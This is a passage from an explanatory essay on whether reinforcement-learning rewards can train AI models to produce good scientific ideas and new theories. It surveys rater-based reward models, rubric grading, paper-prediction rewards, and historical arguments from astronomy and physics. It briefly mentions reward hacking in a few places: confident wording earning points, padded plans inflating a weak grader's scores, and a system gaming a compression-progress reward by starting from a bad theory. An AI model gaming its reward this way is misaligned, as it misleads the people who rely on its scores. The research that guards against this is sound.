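| PhD researcher 2 | 74.7 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5 | 53.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4 | 45.8 |

The two researchers agreed with each other far more than with the language models, and a reward model trained on Haiku's ratings did worse than guessing at predicting the second researcher's ratings. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the reward models trained on language models' ratings also read a literature review, while the two trained on the researchers' ratings did not. Two people are also a very small sample. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a panel of language models can stand in for scientists.

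Gu and colleagues next trained a small generator, with eight billion weights, for each rater. The generator's reward was the score that the rater's reward model gave its idea, minus penalties for weaknesses such as invented claims, repetition of earlier work and impractical plans. To guard against reward hacking, another model rewrote each idea in neutral language before scoring, so that confident wording alone would not earn points.

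Each rater then chose between ideas from their own generator and ideas from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, without knowing which was which. The three language models preferred their own generator in 57 to 68% of 76 comparisons. The first researcher preferred their own in 19 of 30 comparisons and the second in 17. Choosing at random would give at least 19 of 30 about 10% of the time and at least 17 about 29% of the time, so the human results are encouraging but could be luck.

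A further test suggests that the general quality checks contributed more than the personal preferences. GPT-5.6 Terra rated the full version better in 69 of 76 comparisons with a version that lacked the quality penalties, and in 51 with a version that lacked the personal reward. Gu and colleagues did not carry out the proposed studies either.

### Scoring research plans against a checklist

A grader may do better if it knows what a good answer should contain. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) took this information from published papers. For each paper, a language model wrote a research goal, without the solution, and a rubric listing the features a good plan needs. A second model cut the rubric to ten items. One goal was to improve the instructions that tell language models how to use software tools. Its rubric required the method to be fully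 automatic, as the goal stated, and also to stop editing at a sensible point, which the goal did not mention.

The model in training, which had 30 billion weights, was given only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the model graded the plan using the rubric. An item counted as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no obvious flaws. A plan that met eight of ten items scored 0.8. Longer plans tend to cover more items, so the researchers subtracted a penalty from the score of any plan over 750 words.

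Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from before and after training for 100 goals. Three experts examined each goal and had 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and rated them 7.9 out of 10 on average, against 7.3 for the earlier plans. They found the trained model's plans more thorough but more often judged the earlier ones feasible and clear to carry out. They also rated 84% of the items in the automatic rubrics as necessary for a good plan, so the rubrics were fairly sound.

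This is better evidence than a vote among language models. When a panel of leading models graded the same plans, its agreement with the experts was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After about 120 training steps, scores from the grader used in training kept rising, but those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model whose grades did not count towards the reward, no longer kept pace. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly, so the researchers used the model from step 100.

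A rubric drawn from one paper can penalise a good plan that takes a different approach. The reward also depends only on the plan, because the researchers did not run the experiments. They suggest that their training may mostly draw out planning ability that the model already had.

Kumbhar, Mashetty and colleagues (2026), in *COGTRL*, also rewarded research methods with a language model's scores, but without a checklist for each paper. Their models had three billion weights and wrote short reasoning before each step of a method. OpenAI's o3-mini scored the steps on six qualities, including plausibility, novelty and feasibility, and scored the reasoning separately. The reward included a bonus that made good reasoning count for more when the steps were also good. This bonus was the step score multiplied by a constant and by a factor that rose from 0.35 for the worst reasoning to 0.60 for the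 best.

This raised quality scores on goals from artificial intelligence and materials science by an average of 7.85 points over other ways of prompting or training models of the same size. Experts who did not know which model had written which method preferred the new ones 71% of the time, but they judged only the written methods, not the results of using them.

### Predicting a later paper's main idea

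Published papers can also supply the correct answers for training. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a model summaries of two earlier papers and asked it to predict the main idea of a later paper that combined them. Their example is AlphaGo, which combined neural networks that predict good moves with learning from self-play. A language model scored each prediction from 1 to 10 for its similarity to the real idea, and this score was the reward.

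The researchers trained a model with four billion weights on about 10,300 language-processing papers from before July 2023, then tested it on later papers from eight fields. The main test used a different judge model, so the trained model could not benefit from quirks of the judge used in training. Before training, the model's average score was 4.75, about the same as that of the much larger Gemini 3 Pro. A score at that level means the prediction is on the right topic but misses the core contribution. After training, the small model scored about 34% higher than Gemini 3 Pro, even on papers whose two predecessors it had never seen. It improved in every field, although it had trained on only one.

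Two doctoral students rated 30 pairs of predictions and favoured the trained model in about 90% of the comparisons. Two raters is a small sample, but the result makes it less likely that the model had only learned to score well with an automatic judge.

He-Yueya and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward. The larger citation judge from Shanghai rated the trained model's ideas above the untrained model's in 68% of comparisons. The Shanghai team's smaller idea generator, trained on their smaller judge's verdicts, did much worse at predicting later papers, even when given both predecessors. The task was new to it, since it had trained to write an attractive follow-up to one paper. But the result suggests that training a model to score well with a citation judge doesn't teach it to predict what scientists go on to find.

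The choice of the two earlier papers reveals much of the answer. In the 1980s Don Swanson noticed that some papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, while others linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers and toes lose their blood supply in the cold. He proposed fish oil as a treatment. Anyone who gave a model those two sets of papers would already have done the hardest part, which was choosing them. He-Yueya and colleagues deliberately left this step out and used a language model to identify each paper's two main predecessors.

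Their reward also counts only one idea as correct, although two papers can inspire many. When several later papers had the same predecessors, the researchers kept the idea from the most cited one, so citations influence this reward as well. A better idea that nobody has published would earn a low score.

### Comparing proposals with what scientists did next

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely AI proposals match the work of a whole research community. Six language models searched literature published up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computing and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared these with papers published in those areas between January and August 2026.

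They compared the works that each document cited and five parts of its idea: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. They also compared the 2026 papers with one another, because scientists in a field do not all pursue the same ideas. The proposals matched the papers about 26% as well as the papers matched one another on citations, and 18% as well on ideas. The proposals matched the papers far more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

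Zhong and colleagues tested whether low scores meant that the models had found good ideas that scientists overlooked. They asked experts to review the AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The proposals that matched no human paper did worst.

The unusual ideas in this sample were mostly weaker, which is some evidence against the worry that rewarding agreement with scientists would penalise brilliant unusual ideas. But expected success is also a prediction, and experts from the same field may share the field's blind spots. A reviewer in 1967 might well have rated Weinberg's paper below a more conventional one.

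## Whether any score can reward a new theory

Physicists took four years to notice Weinberg's paper, and other theories have waited much longer for recognition. A judge trained on citations learns what scientists value now, so it is bad at judging ideas that would change those values. Sceptics argue from the history of astronomy and physics that no other score would do much better.

### Theories that predict no better at first

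Dwarkesh Patel developed one version of the argument for the Dwarkesh Podcast after interviewing the scientist Michael Nielsen. He argues that training with rewards needs a check soon after each attempt, but that when somebody proposes a new theory, no check available at the time can show that it is better than the old one. DeepSeek's training supports the first claim. Patel relies on cases from astronomy for the second.

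In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus proposed that the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Ptolemy's system, which astronomers had used for about 1,400 years, put the Earth at the centre and moved each planet on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre travelled around a larger circle. Real planets follow ellipses and speed up as they near the Sun. Ptolemy imitated this with the equant, an off-centre point from which the motion looked even. Copernicus disliked the equant and used extra epicycles instead, so his system was no simpler than Ptolemy's. Patel also calls it less accurate, while some historians rate the two about equal. Either way, a score for accuracy would have given astronomers no reason to switch.

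Copernicus did have one advantage in 1543. Mars sometimes seems to move backwards across the sky. In his system this has to happen whenever the Earth overtakes Mars, while Ptolemy had to adjust an epicycle to produce it. Copernicus's system also implied that Venus should show a full set of phases like the Moon's, and Galileo observed them in 1610. But Tycho Brahe's system, in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun, implied the same phases. Patel dates the observation that ruled out Brahe's system to 1838, when astronomers first measured the yearly shift of a star. James Bradley had found other evidence of the Earth's motion in the 1720s, but that was almost two centuries after Copernicus.

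The same reasoning can also succeed once and fail the next time. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there. The long axis of Mercury's orbit also turned 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century more than the theory allowed. Astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity explained the extra turning in 1915. A model rewarded for the reasoning that found Neptune would probably have proposed Vulcan too.

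Newton's defenders could always have kept looking for Vulcan, since it might have been too small for their telescopes or hidden by dust. Finding the planet or the dust would have been a triumph for Newton's theory. Patel concludes that people can tell only in hindsight whether such repairs lead to new predictions or just patch a failing theory.

Patel weakens the argument somewhat by conceding that astronomers must have had ways to judge theories early, since they accepted that the Earth moves long before 1838. He says nobody understands these methods well enough to turn them into a reward. But a model can learn a judgment from examples without anybody writing down the rules, as the citation judges did. Examples of good early judgment about theories are rare, though, and most astronomers in 1543 would have supplied bad ones.

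### An error too small to learn from

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, argues that a language model with the knowledge available to Einstein could not have invented general relativity. He starts from the fact that a model trained to fit data needs a discrepancy between its predictions and the data to learn.

Newton's theory of gravity left almost no prediction errors for a new theory to correct. Physicists had confirmed to one part in a billion that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on. Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly, and astronomers blamed it on a hypothetical planet, Vulcan. Arthur Eddington's team measured the bending of starlight by the Sun only in 1919, four years after Einstein completed general relativity. A model learning to predict the data of 1907 would have had a loss near zero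 and almost no gradient to guide it toward a new theory.

Zahavy infers that Einstein reached his starting assumptions by abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for guessing an explanation of something surprising. He rules out induction, which finds patterns in data, and deduction, which only draws out what the assumptions already contain. Einstein's guess came in 1907, when he imagined a person falling from a roof and realised that the person would feel no gravity. Zahavy thinks language models cannot make such a guess because they have only text and no physical experience. He suggests that simulated worlds in which a model can act, such as later versions of Google DeepMind's Genie, could supply that experience.

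He concedes that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. It might also catch the mistake that led Einstein and Marcel Grossmann to reject nearly correct equations in 1913. It could even have noticed the conflict that started Einstein's search, between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and electromagnetism, which works through fields.

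That last concession matters for a training signal because a program can look for contradictions without new observations. But removing the contradiction would not have been enough. Around 1913 Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory of gravity that fitted special relativity, but it wrongly predicted that starlight would not bend and gave the wrong motion for Mercury. So a tiny error in an old theory's predictions can help to choose between new theories even if it is too small to lead anyone to them. A trainer in 1915 could have rewarded theories for explaining Mercury's 43 arcseconds, but a proposal for Vulcan with a suitable mass and orbit would have earned the same reward.

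Several replies deny that the guess requires physical experience. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) argues that one documented counterexample is enough to refute the universal claim in *LLMs can't jump*. It offers one but does not claim that current models are generally creative. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) concludes that physical experience may be sufficient for such guesses but does not seem necessary every time. Such experience may not be needed, for example, to recognise that two separately developed structures are equivalent.

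*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests part of the question. Each problem has a standard answer that the stated constraints rule out and only one correct answer, apart from differences in naming. Several models abandoned the standard answer and found the correct one. But the researchers supplied the constraints, while Einstein had to decide for himself which ones a theory of gravity should meet. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls Zahavy's limit debatable because laboratory work has confirmed selected predictions from Co-Scientist, Google's hypothesis-writing system. These results weaken the claim that models cannot produce new explanations, though a correct hypothesis in biology is a much smaller step than a new theory of gravity.

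### Prediction inside one framework

A perfect predictor can still leave a field's concepts unchanged, according to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell replaced separate laws of electricity and magnetism with a few equations. These implied the existence of waves that nobody had yet detected, which engineers later used for radio. A program trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted all of those measurements without suggesting radio.

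On the data available in 1905, the scores of special relativity and its rival, Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory, would have been about equal. Physicists had expected light to travel through a medium called the ether, but the Michelson–Morley experiment found no sign of the Earth moving through it. Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide the effect, while Einstein dropped the ether. Einstein's theory proved better because of what followed from it, including E = mc².

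The argument assumes that a trainer decides in advance what the data will describe. William Farr mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London and found that they were most common on low ground, where he thought bad air collected. Low districts were also closer to the polluted Thames. A network trained on Farr's records could have predicted deaths well, but the records were organised around air, not water. The argument is good for a network trained on one table but weaker for a language model, whose training text covers many subjects and rival opinions. John Snow published his suspicion of London's water in 1849, so a model trained on the medical writing of the period would have had both explanations in its data.

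### A network that predicted orbits but not gravity

Johannes Kepler described how planets move, and Newton later explained the motion with a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would also arrive at the force. They simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions scored above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

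They then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces for our own solar system. It predicted the other forces poorly. In a larger test, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times one of the masses, which doesn't involve distance. When the researchers gave a second network the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

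The experiment is fairly strong evidence that very accurate prediction need not produce a theory. But part of the test was hard for a reason unrelated to understanding. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the network could predict paths well without representing that mass, although the force depends on it. This can't explain why distance was missing from some of the formulas. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up to the experiment, says the reason for the failure was still unclear. Vafa and colleagues point out that in 2023 another team recovered the law of gravity from orbits, after building Newton's laws of motion into the network's design. So the result depends on the kind of network as well as on the score.

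### Models trained on old text

A more direct test is to train a language model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could find general relativity. Zahavy's own history suggests that 1911 is too late, because Einstein had the idea about falling in 1907 and wrote about it that year. A complete collection of physics papers up to 1911 would therefore contain the step that Zahavy says models cannot take. A model that succeeded might only have done the deduction, which he concedes models can do. A cut-off in 1906 would test his claim better.

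The first such models were too weak for this. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a model about the size of GPT-2 that was trained on books published between 1880 and 1914. It wrote less fluently and coherently than real authors of the period. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, which had a 1913 cut-off, and uses 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 to check whether later information had leaked into its training.

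In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They suggested testing it on later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines, but reported no results. They did test similar models on exercises in Python, a modern programming language. With a few examples in the prompt and 100 tries per problem, the models solved some exercises, but every correct program was a single line or a small change to an example. For instance, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Success rates rose slowly with model size.

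Leakage of later text into the training data is a serious problem for these tests. Levine and colleagues found that their model had some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though they had tried to filter such text out. A leaked paragraph about curved space could spoil a test of relativity. Their model also had only 13 billion weights, so a failure would have been weak evidence about larger models. They estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT.

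Michael Hla's GPT-1900 comes closest to using discovery as a reward. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model trained on 22 billion tokens from before 1900 and then on physics texts. Reinforcement learning then trained it to reason about why nineteenth-century physics could not explain certain observations, such as light knocking electrons out of metal. This is close to the contradiction signal that Zahavy thinks a model could follow. But someone who knew twentieth-century physics chose the observations, and a physicist in 1900 had no list of which puzzles needed a new theory and which were just bad measurements.

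*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) therefore gives rediscovery limited weight. Its preferred test gives a model an unsolved problem, records beforehand what help people gave the model, and checks the answer by experiment, observation or proof. Checking a new theory this way brings back the delay that Patel describes.

### Rewarding compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed in 2008 that a learning system should earn a reward when it finds a shorter way to describe what it has observed. Lowering prediction loss also shortens a description of the data, but the reward here is for the improvement, and a version of it also counts the length of the theory:

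progress = [L(old theory) + L(data, given old theory)] − [L(new theory) + L(data, given new theory)]

L is a length in bits. "Data, given a theory" means the corrections needed to recover the exact observations from the theory's predictions.

Kepler's work on Mars illustrates the formula. He used Brahe's observations, which were accurate to about 2 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). Without a theory, recording each position on a full circle in steps of 2 arcminutes takes 13.4 bits. A circular orbit that Kepler tried missed some observations by 8 arcminutes, so each correction has nine possible values from −8 to +8 and takes 3.17 bits. If an ellipse is always right to within 2 arcminutes, each correction has three possible values and takes 1.58 bits. Suppose it takes 200 bits to state the circular theory and 250 to state the ellipse. With 1,000 observations, the ellipse reduces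 the total length from 3,370 bits to 1,835, so it scores 1,535. With 20 observations it scores −18, because the shorter corrections save fewer bits than the longer theory adds. Its score becomes positive at the 32nd observation.

Kepler's third law is that the square of a planet's year equals the cube of its distance from the Sun, if we measure both relative to the Earth's. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and the square root of 1.524³ is 1.88, the length of its year in Earth years. Astronomers already had these figures for the six known planets, so the law corrected no error, but it shortens their description. Six periods of three digits each take about 60 bits, so if the law takes 30 bits to state, it saves 30, and that saving is the reward. This counts against Zahavy's premise that a model needs a discrepancy between prediction and data, because a system can earn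 this reward by connecting facts it already predicts perfectly.

The example also shows that compression progress can undervalue an important theory. Newton used Kepler's third law to work out that gravity weakens with the square of distance, but the law scored about a fiftieth as much as the ellipse. The score depends partly on how many observations happen to be in the data, so it can be a poor guide to how much a theory will matter later.

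Rewarding progress avoids an old problem with rewarding surprise. Suppose a system watches 1,000 fair coin tosses. The tosses are unpredictable, so a reward for prediction error would give the system 1 bit per toss for as long as it watched, and it would have no reason to do anything else. A reward for progress would give it nothing, because the tosses take 1,000 bits to describe both before and after learning. A sequence that alternates between heads and tails would give a large reward once, when the system finds the rule, and nothing after that. The system therefore does best by looking for patterns that it can learn but has not learned yet.

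Zahavy replies that such a system would have preferred Vulcan to curved space, and the formula mostly supports him. In 1915 the shortest description was Newton's theory plus a note to add 43 arcseconds per century to Mercury's orbit, which might take 10 bits. General relativity would have earned a reward only if stating it took less than 10 bits more than stating Newton's theory, which is hard to believe. As physicists measured bent starlight and slowed clocks, Newton's theory would have needed another note each time, and relativity would eventually have become the shorter description. The score therefore favours the better theory only after the evidence has arrived. Zahavy adds that Einstein's route went through equations more complicated than the ones he started or finished with, so a system rewarded at each step would have abandoned it.

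A trainer would also have to stop a system from earning a large reward by starting with a deliberately bad theory and improving it. The trainer should therefore measure progress from the best description anybody has found. The length of a theory also depends on the language used to state it. A description of curved space would have been longer in 1815 than in 1915, because mathematicians developed the geometry in between.

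### Rewards for surprise and variety

Other researchers let a model choose its own experience, so the trainer doesn't have to decide in advance what the data will describe. In October 2026 the main recent example was a method that Induction Labs, a start-up, calls intrinsic discovery. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* reports that the model explored a computer terminal, a text window for typing commands, and reached up to five times as many different states as a baseline that followed a fixed strategy. The company says it then trained a second model on only this experience to predict how a terminal responds, and that this model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a held-out test. These are all the company's own claims, and the article cites no independent check.

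Even if the claims hold up, the method rewards variety rather than understanding. Random typing also produces new screens, so a reward for new states can suffer from a version of the coin-toss problem. The second model's score on a held-out test is better evidence that the exploration was useful. But a terminal follows rules that programmers wrote, and learning to predict it is closer to Kepler's achievement than to Newton's.

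Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has spent years on a design that might handle noise better. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains that, instead of predicting every word or pixel, the design predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and leaves out unimportant detail. A robot using Meta's version moved objects it had not seen before. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, wants to combine such models with learning by trial and error. This work attempts the physical grounding that Zahavy asks for, but moving unfamiliar objects is still far from proposing a new law.

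### Shortening the wait

Patel's argument depends on the long delay between a theory and its confirmation. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests avoiding this delay by putting a model in an artificial world with hidden laws and testing whether it can invent a simple theory of that world. The designer knows the laws, so the theory can be checked immediately. The paper proposes this as a test, but a trainer could also use it as a reward and generate as many worlds as the training needs. Similarly, a model whose training data ends at an early date could be rewarded for reaching theories that people have already confirmed. However, there are few major theories, and DeepSeek used tens of thousands of problems to train R1.

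Training in artificial worlds does remove the delay, but the skill may not carry over to the real world. The designer of an artificial world chooses a simple, discoverable law and usually the quantities the model can measure. Farr had neither advantage. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* points out that a model might succeed in such worlds and still find nothing comparable in real physics. Physicists would then have some reason to suspect that few simple, testable theories are left to find.

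### Inventing without a new theory

Much useful invention doesn't need a new theory. The cheaper protein mixture from OpenAI and Ginkgo used existing chemistry, and Swanson found the fish-oil treatment by connecting published papers. The new proofs of 2026 mostly settled questions that mathematicians had already stated. Asimov Press accepts that prediction inside a framework can be very valuable, as with AlphaFold's protein structures. These examples suggest that a score can be worth having even if it doesn't reward new theories, but they don't show whether a score could reward one. A score limited to existing theories also wouldn't help a field such as cholera research before germ theory, where the main obstacle was the framework itself.

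Patel proposes handling the delay another way, by pursuing many theories at once so that nobody has to pick the winner early. He wants individual AI scientists to have stubborn, differing preferences and to keep unpopular ideas alive for decades. His example is William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's weight was measured at 35.5, and more careful measurement gave 35.46, which looked even worse. Almost a century after Prout's proposal, scientists realised that an element can be a mixture of atoms with different weights. Natural chlorine is about three-quarters atoms of weight 35 and one-quarter atoms of weight 37, which gives an average of about 35.5.

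Keeping copies of a model working on unfashionable ideas costs less than keeping people on them, so this is more practical for AI than it was for Prout's followers. But it doesn't provide a training signal, because we still don't learn whether a theory is right until decades later, and somebody has to decide which theories deserve expensive experiments in the meantime. Training with rewards may also make models less likely to pursue unfashionable ideas. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it cut the variety of a model's answers by about half, and rewarding agreement with the best measurements of chlorine's atomic weight would have trained Prout's idea out of every copy.
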